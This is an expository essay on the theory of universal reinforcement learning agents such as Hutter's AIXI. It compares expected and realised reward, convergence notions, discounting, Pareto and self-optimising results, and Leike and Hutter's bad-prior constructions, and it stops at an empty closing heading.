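# How to judge universal learning agents: expected reward, realised reward and convergence with high probability

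## Universal agents, value and the question raised in 2002

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act from numerical rewards. The agent starts without knowing the rules of its environment and has to work out which behaviour earns reward by trying actions and observing what follows. Most algorithms suit one type of environment, usually one with few enough states that the agent can visit each of them many times. A universal agent is a reinforcement learner meant to do well in every environment of a very large class, for example every environment that a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has developed the mathematical theory of such agents since 2000. The theory's usual measure of performance is the expected sum of rewards, which averages over all the ways a run could go, although an agent gets only one run. In 2002 Hutter proposed looking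 for other measures, and in particular studying the reward that the agent actually receives.

### The agent, the environment and the mixture

The agent and environment interact in numbered steps. At step $k$ the agent chooses an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$ between 0 and 1. Assuming this range loses no generality, because a linear rescaling maps any bounded range of rewards to it. Rewards can be sparse. In chess, for example, the reward might be 0 after every move except the last.

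The history at step $k$ is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action. This dependence can reach back any number of steps, so a reward can depend on an action the agent took a million steps earlier. This setting is much more general than the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Hutter uses the general setting throughout *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002).

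An environment class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of environments in which one and the same policy has to do well. The theory assumes that the true environment, written $\mu$, belongs to the class, and that the agent does not know which member it is. A Bayesian agent handles this ignorance by acting as if it faced the mixture, the weighted average of all environments in the class:

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu, \qquad w_\nu>0,\quad \sum_{\nu} w_\nu = 1.$$

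The weight $w_\nu$ is the agent's initial degree of belief that $\nu$ is the true environment. As the run proceeds, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that $\nu$ gave to what the agent has seen, and divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it. For example, suppose a single lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in one candidate environment and 0.2 in another, and each environment starts with weight ½. The mixture then gives a probability of 0.5 to a reward on the first pull. If the reward comes, the weight of the first environment rises to 0.8, and the mixture's probability of a reward on the next pull becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The mixture's predictions therefore depend on earlier pulls, even though the reward probability within each environment is fixed.

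AIXI is the mixture agent for the largest class of environments in common use. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can at least approximate from below. Each environment $\nu$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a fixed universal machine. Simpler environments therefore start with more weight, but every environment in the class starts with some. At each step AIXI considers every sequence of future actions and responses, averages over the responses using the mixture's probabilities, maximises over its own actions, and takes the first action of the best plan. No program can carry out this calculation exactly. Hutter offers AIXI as a definition of the ideal that practical agents approximate, which makes it more important to say in what sense it is ideal.

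### Value as the mean of a random quantity

Suppose the agent runs for $m$ steps. Its realised reward is the sum $r_1+\dots+r_m$ of what it received in that run. This sum is a random variable: the same policy in the same environment can produce a different sum the next time. The value of a policy $\pi$ in the environment $\mu$ is the mean of this random variable,

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu,m} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1+\dots+r_m\,],$$

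where the expectation runs over all histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ can produce together. One can also start at a later step $k$, hold the history up to that point fixed, and take the expectation of $r_k+\dots+r_m$. For a hundred pulls of a lever that pays 1 with probability 0.6 the value is 60. A run that brings in 54 or 67 is quite ordinary, since the standard deviation is about 4.9.

The distinction disappears when nothing is random, because a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment has only one possible run. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) begins by defining the agent's total utility as the sum of rewards in that run. He introduces the expectation when he replaces the environment with a probability distribution, which can represent either an environment that behaves randomly or someone's ignorance about a deterministic one.

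A mixture agent maximises its value in the mixture, which is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$. If a policy has value 90 in one environment and 10 in another, and the two have equal weights, its mixture value is 50, although it doesn't earn an average of 50 in either environment. The theorems about how good the agent is, however, concern $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, its value in the true environment, which the agent cannot compute.

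The sum has to include rewards beyond the next one, as a small example shows. It is adapted from a function minimisation example in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Two buttons each have a fixed, unknown penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and the agent wants low penalties. It presses the first button and receives a penalty of 2. The other button's expected penalty is 2.5, so an agent that minimises only the next penalty keeps pressing the first button forever.

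Now suppose the agent counts the cost of all $n$ remaining steps. Staying costs $2n$. Trying the other button costs 2.5 on average, after which the agent can keep the button with the lower cost, at an expected (1+2+2+2)/4 = 1.75 per step. Trying it therefore has the lower expected total cost when $2.5+1.75(n-1)<2n$, that is, when more than three steps remain. The agent explores without a separate exploration rule because it counts enough future steps. But the result depends on how many future steps count, and $m$ is usually unknown in advance.

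### Discounting and the effective horizon

Letting $m$ go to infinity does not remove the problem. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an environment in which the agent receives a single reward, $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the step at which it first chooses a certain action. With a lifetime of $m$ steps, the best plan is to wait until step $m$. In the limit, the agent waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that always plans over just the next few steps also fails in this environment, because at every step it looks better to wait one step longer.

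The usual remedy is to discount. Give step $i$ a weight $\gamma_i>0$ such that all the weights have a finite sum, and write $\Gamma_k=\gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\dots$ for the weight that remains at step $k$. The discounted value at step $k$, given the history so far, is

$$V_{k} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\gamma_k r_k+\gamma_{k+1}r_{k+1}+\dots\,].$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_k$ makes the value a weighted average of future rewards, so it stays between 0 and 1. The division does not change which policy is best. Without it, the value would shrink to zero for every policy in every environment, because the remaining weight does, and any two policies would look equally good in the long run.

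The effective horizon is the number of future steps that carry about half of the remaining weight $\Gamma_k$. In the 2006 paper Hutter defines it as the smallest $h$ with $\Gamma_{k+h}\le\tfrac12\Gamma_k$. Geometric discounting, the standard choice, sets $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for a fixed $\gamma<1$. Then $\Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k=\gamma^h$ does not depend on $k$, so the horizon is the same at every age. With $\gamma=0.95$ it is 14 steps. With weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which are close to $1/k^2$ for large $k$, the sum telescopes to $\Gamma_k=1/k$, so the horizon is $k$ steps and always equals the agent's current age.

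| Weight of step $k$ | Remaining weight $\Gamma_k$ | Effective horizon | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95^k$ | $20\cdot 0.95^k$ | constant | 14 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | 1,000 |
| $k^{-3/2}$ | about $2/\sqrt{k}$ | about $3k$ | about 3,000 |
| $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | about $1/\ln k$ | about $k^2$ | about 1,000,000 |

In the two-button example, trying the unknown button gives up 0.5 now and gains 0.25 at each later step, so it is worth doing at step $k$ only if $\Gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k>2$. Under geometric discounting this ratio is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ at every step, so an agent with $\gamma=0.6$ never tries the button. Under the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ the ratio is $k$, so from step 3 onwards trying the button is better than never trying it, and the best plan is to try it at step 4 or 5. Hutter notes that in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payout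 probabilities, the Bayes-optimal policy can also settle permanently on an inferior lever for any fixed $\gamma<1$.

Hutter proves that for any bounded reward sequence and any non-increasing, summable discount, the average reward over the first $m$ steps and the discounted future reward from step $k$ on have the same limit if both limits exist. The average of the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … converges to ½, but their geometrically discounted value has no limit because it keeps alternating between $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ and $1/(1+\gamma)$. If the horizon grows in proportion to $k$, as it does for the discount $1/k^2$, one limit exists exactly when the other does. These results concern a single fixed sequence of rewards, so they apply to the rewards received in one run as well as to a deterministic environment.

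### What it can mean for a random reward to converge

Let the realised average $X_m$ be the realised reward of the first $m$ steps divided by $m$, and let $c$ be the average that a well-informed agent could achieve. The statement "the agent's average reward converges to $c$" can mean at least four things.

- Convergence of the expectation: $\mathbb{E}[X_m]\to c$.
- Convergence in mean: $\mathbb{E}\,|X_m-c|\to 0$.
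- Convergence in probability: for every $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that $|X_m-c|>\varepsilon$ tends to 0.
- Almost sure convergence: with probability one over the runs, the sequence $X_1,X_2,\dots$ converges to $c$.

If the best achievable average has no limit, the same definitions apply to the difference between the two sequences.

Because $X_m$ and $c$ lie between 0 and 1, convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent. Convergence in mean implies convergence in probability because, by Markov's inequality, the probability that $|X_m-c|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $\mathbb{E}|X_m-c|/\varepsilon$. Conversely, $\mathbb{E}|X_m-c|$ is at most $\varepsilon$ plus that probability, since $|X_m-c|$ never exceeds 1. Almost sure convergence implies both, and either implies that the expectation converges.

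None of the remaining implications holds in general. For example, if a single coin toss at the start makes all rewards 1 or all rewards 0, the expected average is ½ from the first step on, but every run has an average of 0 or 1. However, if $\mathbb{E}[X_m]\to1$, then $X_m$ also converges to 1 in mean, because no run can have an average above 1 to offset lower averages in other runs.

Separating convergence in probability from almost sure convergence takes a little more work, since an average over many steps moves slowly. Let the rewards come in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Block $n$ is bad, meaning all its rewards are 0, with probability $1/n$, independently of the other blocks. Otherwise all its rewards are 1. At any late step the recent blocks were very probably good, so the realised average converges to 1 in probability. But the sum of the $1/n$ is infinite, so almost every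 run contains infinitely many bad blocks. Each bad block is longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the average is below ½ when it ends. An inspection at one late step will therefore almost certainly find an average close to 1, even though in almost every run the average falls below ½ infinitely often.

All four notions describe a limit and are silent about when the agent gets close to it. A bound that holds with high probability fills this gap. It fixes a small $\delta$ and states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap after $m$ steps is at most some explicit $\varepsilon(m,\delta)$. For a lever that pays 1 with probability $p$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

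$$|X_m-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

After 10,000 pulls, the right-hand side is 0.0136 for $\delta=0.05$. If such a bound exists for every $\delta$ and shrinks to zero as $m$ grows, convergence in probability follows. Almost sure convergence requires more. It is sufficient that, for each fixed $\varepsilon$, the probabilities of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ have a finite sum over all $m$. The lever meets this condition because these probabilities fall exponentially as $m$ grows.

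The value from step $k$ on depends on the history, which is random, so the value is also a random variable. When Hutter proves in the 2002 paper that a discounted value converges "with probability one", the probability refers to the history up to step $k$. Rewards after step $k$ enter the value only through their expectation, so the result does not directly describe realised reward.

### The outlook of 2002 and the list of 2009

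The 2002 paper establishes two properties of mixture agents, both concerning expected reward. They are Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy has at least the same value in every environment of the class and a higher value in one. They are also self-optimising, meaning their value approaches the best achievable value in every environment of the class, provided that some policy can do this.

In the closing outlook, Hutter suggests deriving bounds for finite numbers of steps, which may need extra assumptions about the environment, such as how quickly the effects of its past fade. He also suggests looking for other performance criteria, especially for AIXI's weights and for the Speed Prior, a weighting by Jürgen Schmidhuber that also takes computing time into account. The last sentence turns from expected to actual reward: "studying convergence with high probability of the actual reward sum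 would be interesting." Hutter does not specify what the sum should converge to. A sum of rewards generally grows without limit, so to make the question definite one has to divide the sum by $m$ or compare it with the reward of a better-informed agent.

For the other criteria, Hutter refers to his 2000 report, which contains at least one real alternative. It follows the agent along its own history and compares each action with the one an agent that knew $\mu$ would choose from there. Let $D_n$ be the expected number of disagreements in the first $n$ steps. Hutter calls an environment asymptotically learnable if $D_n/n\to0$, and suggests weighting each disagreement by the size of the resulting loss. A single disastrous choice at the start then counts as one error, whereas the sum of rewards would include the loss of everything afterwards. He thought this was fairer to an agent that had too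 little information to choose well. He expected AIXI to pass the test in every environment of practical relevance, but he gave no proof, and $D_n$ is itself an expectation.

The same report shows why strong guarantees were hard to obtain. Suppose that exactly one of $N$ actions ever earns a reward. Whatever order a policy tries them in, there is an environment in which it fails $N-1$ times. Describing the right action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the number of errors can be exponential in the complexity of the environment. In sequence prediction, where the agent's guesses do not influence what it sees, the number of errors grows only in proportion to the complexity. Hutter acknowledged what this meant for the claim that his agent was optimal: "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove."

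He returned to the difficulty in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). By then he regarded prediction as largely settled and the optimality of AIXI as open. The main problem, as he put it there, was to find a notion of optimality that is strong enough to mean something and that an agent can still satisfy; proving that AIXI satisfies it would come after that. He listed four approaches:

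- working through the notions that statistics and control theory already offer, such as consistency, efficiency, and convergence in the limit or after finitely many steps;
- restricting the environment class, since value bounds are easier to state and prove for, say, Markov environments;
- proving relative results, which show that a mixture agent has a desirable property whenever some policy has it;
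- investigating separate abilities, such as planning or learning, mathematically.

The relative results set the most lenient standard of these. Hutter argued that failing at a task no policy can solve should not count against the mixture agent. He also mentioned that one could simply call AIXI optimal by construction, because it maximises its own mixture value. Theorems comparing it with an agent that knows $\mu$ would then measure how much harder it is to act without knowing $\mu$. That seems a defensible use of "optimal", but it leaves all the same theorems to prove.

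A criterion can be too strong or too weak for Hutter's purpose. It is too strong if it requires the expected average reward to approach the optimum in every computable environment. No policy can achieve this, because some of these environments contain traps, where no later action can restore the reward that was available before. Pareto optimality is too weak, since Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments.

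## Pareto optimality and convergence of the expected reward

Both properties that Hutter proved for mixture agents in 2002 follow from the linearity of value. Because the mixture averages the probabilities of histories, a policy's value in the mixture, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, is the weighted average of its values $V^{\pi}_\nu$ in each environment $\nu$. The mixture policy $\pi^\xi$ maximises this average, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy reaches in $\nu$.

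### Pareto optimality and its balanced version

If some policy $\pi$ had at least as high a value as $\pi^\xi$ in every environment of the class and a higher value in one of them, the weighted sum of its values would also be higher, because every weight is positive. That would mean $V^{\pi}_\xi>V^{\pi^\xi}_\xi$. But $\pi^\xi$ has the highest mixture value by definition, so no such $\pi$ exists and the mixture policy is Pareto optimal.

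The argument works for any class and any positive weights, which suggests that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. An agent that puts 99.9% of its weight on one environment satisfies it, and so does an agent that spreads its weight evenly. $\pi^\xi$ would still be Pareto optimal even if another policy earned far more in a thousand environments and slightly less in one.

Hutter therefore added balanced Pareto optimality, which limits such trades. For every policy $\pi$,

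$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\bigl(V^{\pi^\xi}_\nu-V^{\pi}_\nu\bigr)\;\ge\;0 .$$

The inequality follows from linearity, because the left-hand side equals $V^{\pi^\xi}_\xi-V^{\pi}_\xi$, which cannot be negative. Suppose $\pi$ does worse than the mixture policy only in environment $\lambda$, by $d$. Its advantage in any other environment $\eta$ is then at most $d\,w_\lambda/w_\eta$. Under AIXI's weights, this ratio is 1,024 if the shortest program for $\eta$ is ten bits longer than the one for $\lambda$. Giving up one unit of reward in the simpler environment could then bring up to 1,024 units in the more complex one. The most that could be gained in the other direction is about 0.001 units.

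Balanced Pareto optimality restates the maximisation of mixture value as a comparison between policies, so any reason to doubt the mixture's weights is also a reason to doubt the criterion.

### The self-optimising theorem

The second property compares the agent with the optimum. For each lifetime $m$, take a policy $\tilde\pi_m$. The sequence of these policies is self-optimising in expected reward if

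$$\frac{1}{m}\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu,m}-V^{\tilde\pi_m}_{\nu,m}\bigr)\to 0\quad\text{for every }\nu\text{ in the class.}$$

Hutter proved that if some sequence of policies is self-optimising, then the mixture policies $\pi^\xi_m$ are too. The agent's designer doesn't need to know what the successful policies are or how they work.

The proof needs two inequalities. Leaving out the index $m$,

$$w_\mu\bigl(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi^\xi}_\mu\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi^\xi}_\nu\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^*_\nu-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\bigr).$$

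The first inequality holds because no policy exceeds the optimum, so the extra terms in the sum are never negative. The second holds because $\pi^\xi$ maximises $\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu$, so it has the smallest weighted shortfall of all policies. After dividing by $m$, we only need to show that the right-hand side goes to zero. This is immediate for a finite class. For an infinite class, we pick finitely many environments that carry all but $\varepsilon$ of the total weight. The others contribute at most $\varepsilon$, since the shortfall per step never exceeds 1, and after enough steps the chosen ones also contribute at most $\varepsilon$. The weighted average is then at most $2\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

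The same inequalities give a bound for finite lifetimes. If the shortfall of $\tilde\pi_m$ is at most $\Delta(m)$ in every environment, then

$$V^*_{\mu,m}-V^{\pi^\xi_m}_{\mu,m}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta(m)}{w_\mu}.$$

The factor $1/w_\mu$ is harmless for a class of four equally weighted environments. If a reference policy loses 100 units of reward, the mixture policy loses at most 400. With AIXI-style weights the factor is about $2^{K(\mu)}$, so for an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound on the loss is multiplied by about $10^{30}$.

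No smaller factor works in general. Suppose there are $n$ doors, exactly one of which leads to reward 0 forever, while the others lead to reward 1 forever. The class contains one environment for each possible bad door, each with weight $1/n$. A policy that picks a door at random loses $m/n$ in expectation in every environment. Every door has the same mixture value, so a mixture policy may always open the first one. In the environment where the first door is bad, this policy loses $m$, which is $n$ times as much and exactly equals the bound.

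### The rate for ergodic Markov decision processes

The theorem is only useful for classes in which some policy succeeds. Hutter showed that ergodic Markov decision processes form such a class. In a Markov decision process, the latest observation is the state, and he called the process ergodic if at least one policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Many authors require this of every policy. His weaker condition still excludes traps, because the agent can reach any state from any other.

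His proof, given only in outline, uses a crude policy that acts at random for the first $k_0$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from those steps, and then follows the best policy for the estimated process until the lifetime ends. The random phase lowers the average reward by at most $k_0/m$. The estimates are off by roughly $1/\sqrt{k_0}$, which lowers the average reward afterwards by an amount of the same order. A longer random phase increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two balance at $k_0\approx m^{2/3}$, where both are about $m^{-1/3}$. With a million steps, the policy explores for 10,000 steps, and each loss is about 0.01 per step, up to constants.

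So in each environment $\nu$ the shortfall in average reward is at most $c_\nu m^{-1/3}$. By the theorem, the mixture policies for a finite class converge at the same rate, with a new constant that contains $1/w_\mu$. For an infinite class they still converge, but the constants $c_\nu$ may be unbounded across environments, and Hutter claimed no rate.

These constants can be enormous. His argument relies on random actions reaching every state, but the chance of reaching a given state within $S-1$ steps is only guaranteed to be at least $(T/A)^{S-1}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the smallest non-zero transition probability. For ten states, two actions and $T=\tfrac12$, this is one in 262,144. Small weights also weaken the bound. Even with all $c_\nu=1$, a weight of $2^{-20}$ means that the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only for lifetimes of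 about $10^{21}$ steps or more. The mixture policy may well do better, since the proof doesn't take into account how it learns.

Bandits and the prediction of independent, identically distributed symbols are special cases of ergodic processes. Hutter also listed repeated games and some partially observable processes as classes with self-optimising policies, but deferred the proofs.

### Two doors and no way back

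The smallest class without a self-optimising policy has two environments. In both, the agent's first action opens the left door or the right door, and later actions have no effect. In one environment, the left door leads to reward 1 at every step and the right door to reward 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The example goes back to Hutter's 2000 report, where the two outcomes are heaven and hell.

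An agent that knows its environment earns $m$ in $m$ steps. An agent that does not know it opens the left door with some probability $p$, so its expected average reward is $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. The shortfalls, $1-p$ and $p$, add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, however large $m$ becomes. Therefore, no sequence of policies is self-optimising in this class or in any larger class that contains both environments, such as AIXI's class of all computable environments. The premise of the 2002 theorem is false for that class, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI.

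Every policy is Pareto optimal here, since raising $p$ increases the expected reward in one environment by exactly as much as it reduces it in the other. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't favour the mixture policy over any other. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture policy always opens the left door. Its average expected reward is 0.6, but it receives either 1 or 0, depending on the environment.

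Learning cannot help, because the agent has to choose a door before it has any evidence, and it gets its first evidence only by experiencing the consequences of that choice. If a corridor led back to the doors, an agent behind the wrong door could return and try the other one, losing a few steps. The process would then be ergodic, and the shortfall per step would go to zero as $m$ grows.

### The discounted version

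Hutter himself pointed out that the theorem for averages has a drawback, because it concerns a different policy for each lifetime. The mixture policies for 1,000 and 2,000 steps may differ from the first action on, so the theorem does not describe one agent that improves as it gets older. To get a result for a single agent, he turned to the discounted value from step $k$ on and let $k$ grow.

We write $V^{\pi}_{\nu,k}$ for this value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, given the history so far. Suppose there are policies $\tilde\pi_k$ such that, in every environment $\nu$, the gap $V^*_{\nu,k}-V^{\tilde\pi_k}_{\nu,k}$ goes to zero with probability one. Then $V^*_{\mu,k}-V^{\pi^\xi}_{\mu,k}$ also goes to zero with probability one in the true environment $\mu$. Here $\pi^\xi$ is now one fixed policy.

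The proof repeats the two inequalities with the agent's weights at step $k$. The shortfall is at most the weighted average of the reference policies' shortfalls divided by $w_{\mu,k}$, the current weight of the true environment. The proof must therefore also show that misleading evidence does not drive $w_{\mu,k}$ towards zero. The ratio $w_\mu/w_{\mu,k}$ equals the mixture's probability of the history divided by the true environment's probability of it. This ratio starts at 1, and its expected next value under $\mu$ is never higher than its current value. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, a non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability one, so $w_{\mu,k}$ stays away from zero.

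The single lever from the previous section illustrates this step. The probability of a reward is 0.8 under the true hypothesis and 0.5 under the rival. Both start with weight ½, so the ratio of the rival's weight to the true hypothesis's weight starts at 1. It becomes 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 after a reward and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 after a miss. Its expected value after one step is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, the same as its starting value.

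The premise guarantees that the gap in $\nu$ vanishes with probability one under $\nu$, but the actual history comes from $\mu$. On histories where this guarantee fails, Bayes' rule drives the weight of $\nu$ to zero, so its term still disappears from the average.

Doob's theory also shows that the probability of the ratio ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weight of the true environment never falls below $\delta w_\mu$. This explains the rate Hutter gave for finite classes. If the reference policies have a shortfall of order $\Delta(k)$, the mixture policy has one of order $\Delta(k)/\delta$ with probability $1-\delta$. This resembles the high-probability convergence he asked for at the end of the same paper, but the quantity that converges is a value, which still averages the rewards from step $k$ on.

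The theorem treats past actions differently, taking them as given. Its conclusion holds for every sequence of past actions for which the premise holds. The agent's own sequence is hard to characterise in advance, so in practice one proves the premise for all sequences. The optimum $V^*_{\mu,k}$ is therefore the best value any policy could still achieve from the present history, including any damage the agent has already done. In the two-door class, every policy has the same value from the second step on, so the premise holds trivially. By the theorem, an agent behind the wrong door, with reward 0 forever, has converged to the optimum. The same agent fails under the average version. Later notions of asymptotic optimality start from this change of standard.

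For ergodic Markov decision processes, the premise holds if $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k\to1$, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit. The reference policy explores from step $k$ and then exploits. If the exploration phase lengthens slowly enough as $k$ grows, its share of the remaining discount weight tends to zero. The discount $1/k^2$ satisfies the condition, but geometric discounting does not. Its horizon never grows, so an exploration phase long enough for accurate estimates would use up most of the remaining weight.

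### The measures in the report of 2000

The outlook of the 2002 paper cites chapter 6 of the 2000 report for other performance criteria, but that chapter deals with strategic games such as chess and defines no such criteria. The introduction correctly cites chapter 6 for adversarial environments like chess, and cites the report as a whole for properties weaker than self-optimisation. Those properties are in section 4 of the report, so the 6 in the outlook is probably an error for 4, though nothing else in the paper confirms this.

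Section 4 starts from a value bound. Hutter asked for one policy whose expected reward in every environment is at least that of any other policy, minus a term that grows more slowly than the reward. This amounts to self-optimisation, and he used the two doors to show that no policy achieves it in general. He expected the bound to hold in passive environments, where the agent's actions have no influence on what comes next. The main example is guessing the next symbol of a sequence. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors on average, the universal predictor makes at most

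$$H+\sqrt{4EH+H^2}$$

more, where $H$ is about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For a source of 100 bits and $E=10{,}000$ this allows some 1,740 extra errors, or 17%. For $E=1{,}000{,}000$ it allows about 16,700, which is under 2%.

That bound holds for a predictor designed for the task. For AIXI on the same task, Hutter proved only a much weaker bound, which is limited to deterministic sequences and an agent that plans one step ahead. Each wrong guess lowers the mixture's probability of the history by at least about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. The probability starts at 1 and cannot become negative, so the agent makes at most about $2^K$ errors. For the special predictor, each error at least halves the probability, because its probabilities for the two possible symbols sum to 1. This argument doesn't carry over to AIXI, which compares the probabilities of reward for two different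 actions, and these need not sum to 1. Hutter suspected that a bound proportional to $K$ also holds for AIXI, because he could not construct a sequence on which it does worse.

The count of disagreements with an informed agent, described in the previous section, faces a related obstacle. The mixture's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities only for the actions that the agent takes. For these, the expected total squared error over all steps is at most about $\tfrac12K(\mu)\ln2$, or 35 for an environment of 100 bits. To choose correctly, the agent also has to predict the results of the other actions, and pulling one lever of a bandit for a thousand steps reveals nothing about the lever next to it. Hutter called an environment "uniform" if the error on untried actions is at most a constant times the error on the chosen one. He stated that in uniform environments the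 weighted count grows more slowly than the number of steps, as long as the horizon is bounded. He conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform.

Uniformity was one of several restrictions he proposed as a basis for future bounds. In a forgetful environment, the influence of the distant past fades. In a farsighted one, the best next action converges as the lifetime grows. A factorisable environment consists of independent episodes, like a series of chess games. The report names these classes but proves bounds for only a few special cases.

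The last measure is an order relation that counts one policy as at least as intelligent as another if, after every possible history, its expected future reward in the mixture is at least as high. The order is only partial, since each of two policies may have the higher expected reward after different histories. AIXI is at the top by definition. Hutter believed that the relation captures the intuitive meaning of intelligence, and said that a proof of its reliability would establish AIXI's optimality. But the relation compares policies using the same mixture that defines AIXI. Balanced Pareto optimality makes the same comparison only at the start of the run, so an objection to the choice of mixture applies to both.

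### Bad priors

AIXI's weights depend on a universal machine, the reference computer that defines program length. In prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, because changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that nothing comparable holds for agents that act.

They also gave a short proof that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, the result that ended the previous section. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ improves on a policy $\pi$. The two must choose differently after some history that both can produce, at a step with positive discount weight. An environment can replay the observations and rewards of this history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A program for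 this environment has to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not. But $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi$ in it, which contradicts the assumption. The theorem of 2002 remains true in this class, but it no longer distinguishes the mixture policy from any other.

Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however poor. Let $\nu$ be the environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent acts as $\pi$ would, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

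$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The new mixture still gives every computable environment a positive weight, as a universal mixture must. Its weights sum to less than 1, which the theory permits. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both components assign the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent remains 99% sure that any deviation means reward 0 forever. The value of deviating is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.0099. Following $\pi$ has the same value as in the original mixture, so the agent keeps following $\pi$ as long as that value exceeds 0.01.

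According to Leike and Hutter, this can make AIXI stay forever on any lever with a non-zero expected reward in a bandit problem. In a prediction task, it can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, and so earn less than an agent that guesses at random. The threat only affects an agent that plans ahead, so AIXI still predicts well with a horizon of a single step.

A second construction, the indifference prior, makes all policies equally good in the mixture for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two possible actions, the machine reads $m$ random bits at the start of each program and uses them to flip the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all programs, the responses no longer depend on what the agent does, so its behaviour is determined by how it breaks ties. This prior seems the less worrying of the two, because the machine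 has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and the result fails once the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss as an oddity. Its machine can run any program for the original machine with roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, about 7 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of $\pi$, which is short for a simple policy. A rule that admits only machines with short translations to and from a reference machine would therefore admit this one, and the reference machine would still have to be chosen. Leike and Hutter wanted to class such machines as unnatural, but nobody had a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

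A policy is balanced Pareto optimal relative to a given mixture exactly when it has the highest value in that mixture at the start of the run, so whether it has this property depends on the mixture chosen. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this value as a measure of intelligence in 2007. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any mixture used for scoring, some version of AIXI built on another universal mixture scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score. AIXI can also score badly if it is kept fixed and the mixture used for scoring is changed. If the new mixture gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever, AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, while every policy that starts differently scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. Every computable policy, including one that always does nothing,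 scores within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible score under some universal mixture.

They concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". That seems right for AIXI with a free choice of machine, at least as of 2015. The only criterion they thought might still be meaningful in the full class was a weak form of asymptotic optimality, which AIXI does not satisfy.

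The self-optimising theorem still guarantees convergence, for any positive weights, when the mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the effective horizon grows without limit. The environment behind the dogmatic prior contains a trap, so it is not in this class, and a bad choice of weights can only slow the agent down through the factor $1/w_\mu$. But the restriction has to apply to the agent's mixture, not just to the true environment. AIXI may never try the second lever of an ergodic bandit, because its mixture also contains environments in which that lever is a trap.

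The value that AIXI expects from following its own policy also converges, with probability one, to the true value of that policy. For example, if an AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps pulling a lever that gives a reward of 0.3 per step, it will eventually expect 0.3 per step from that lever, but it may never find out that the lever next to it gives 0.9.

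## What an expectation leaves out

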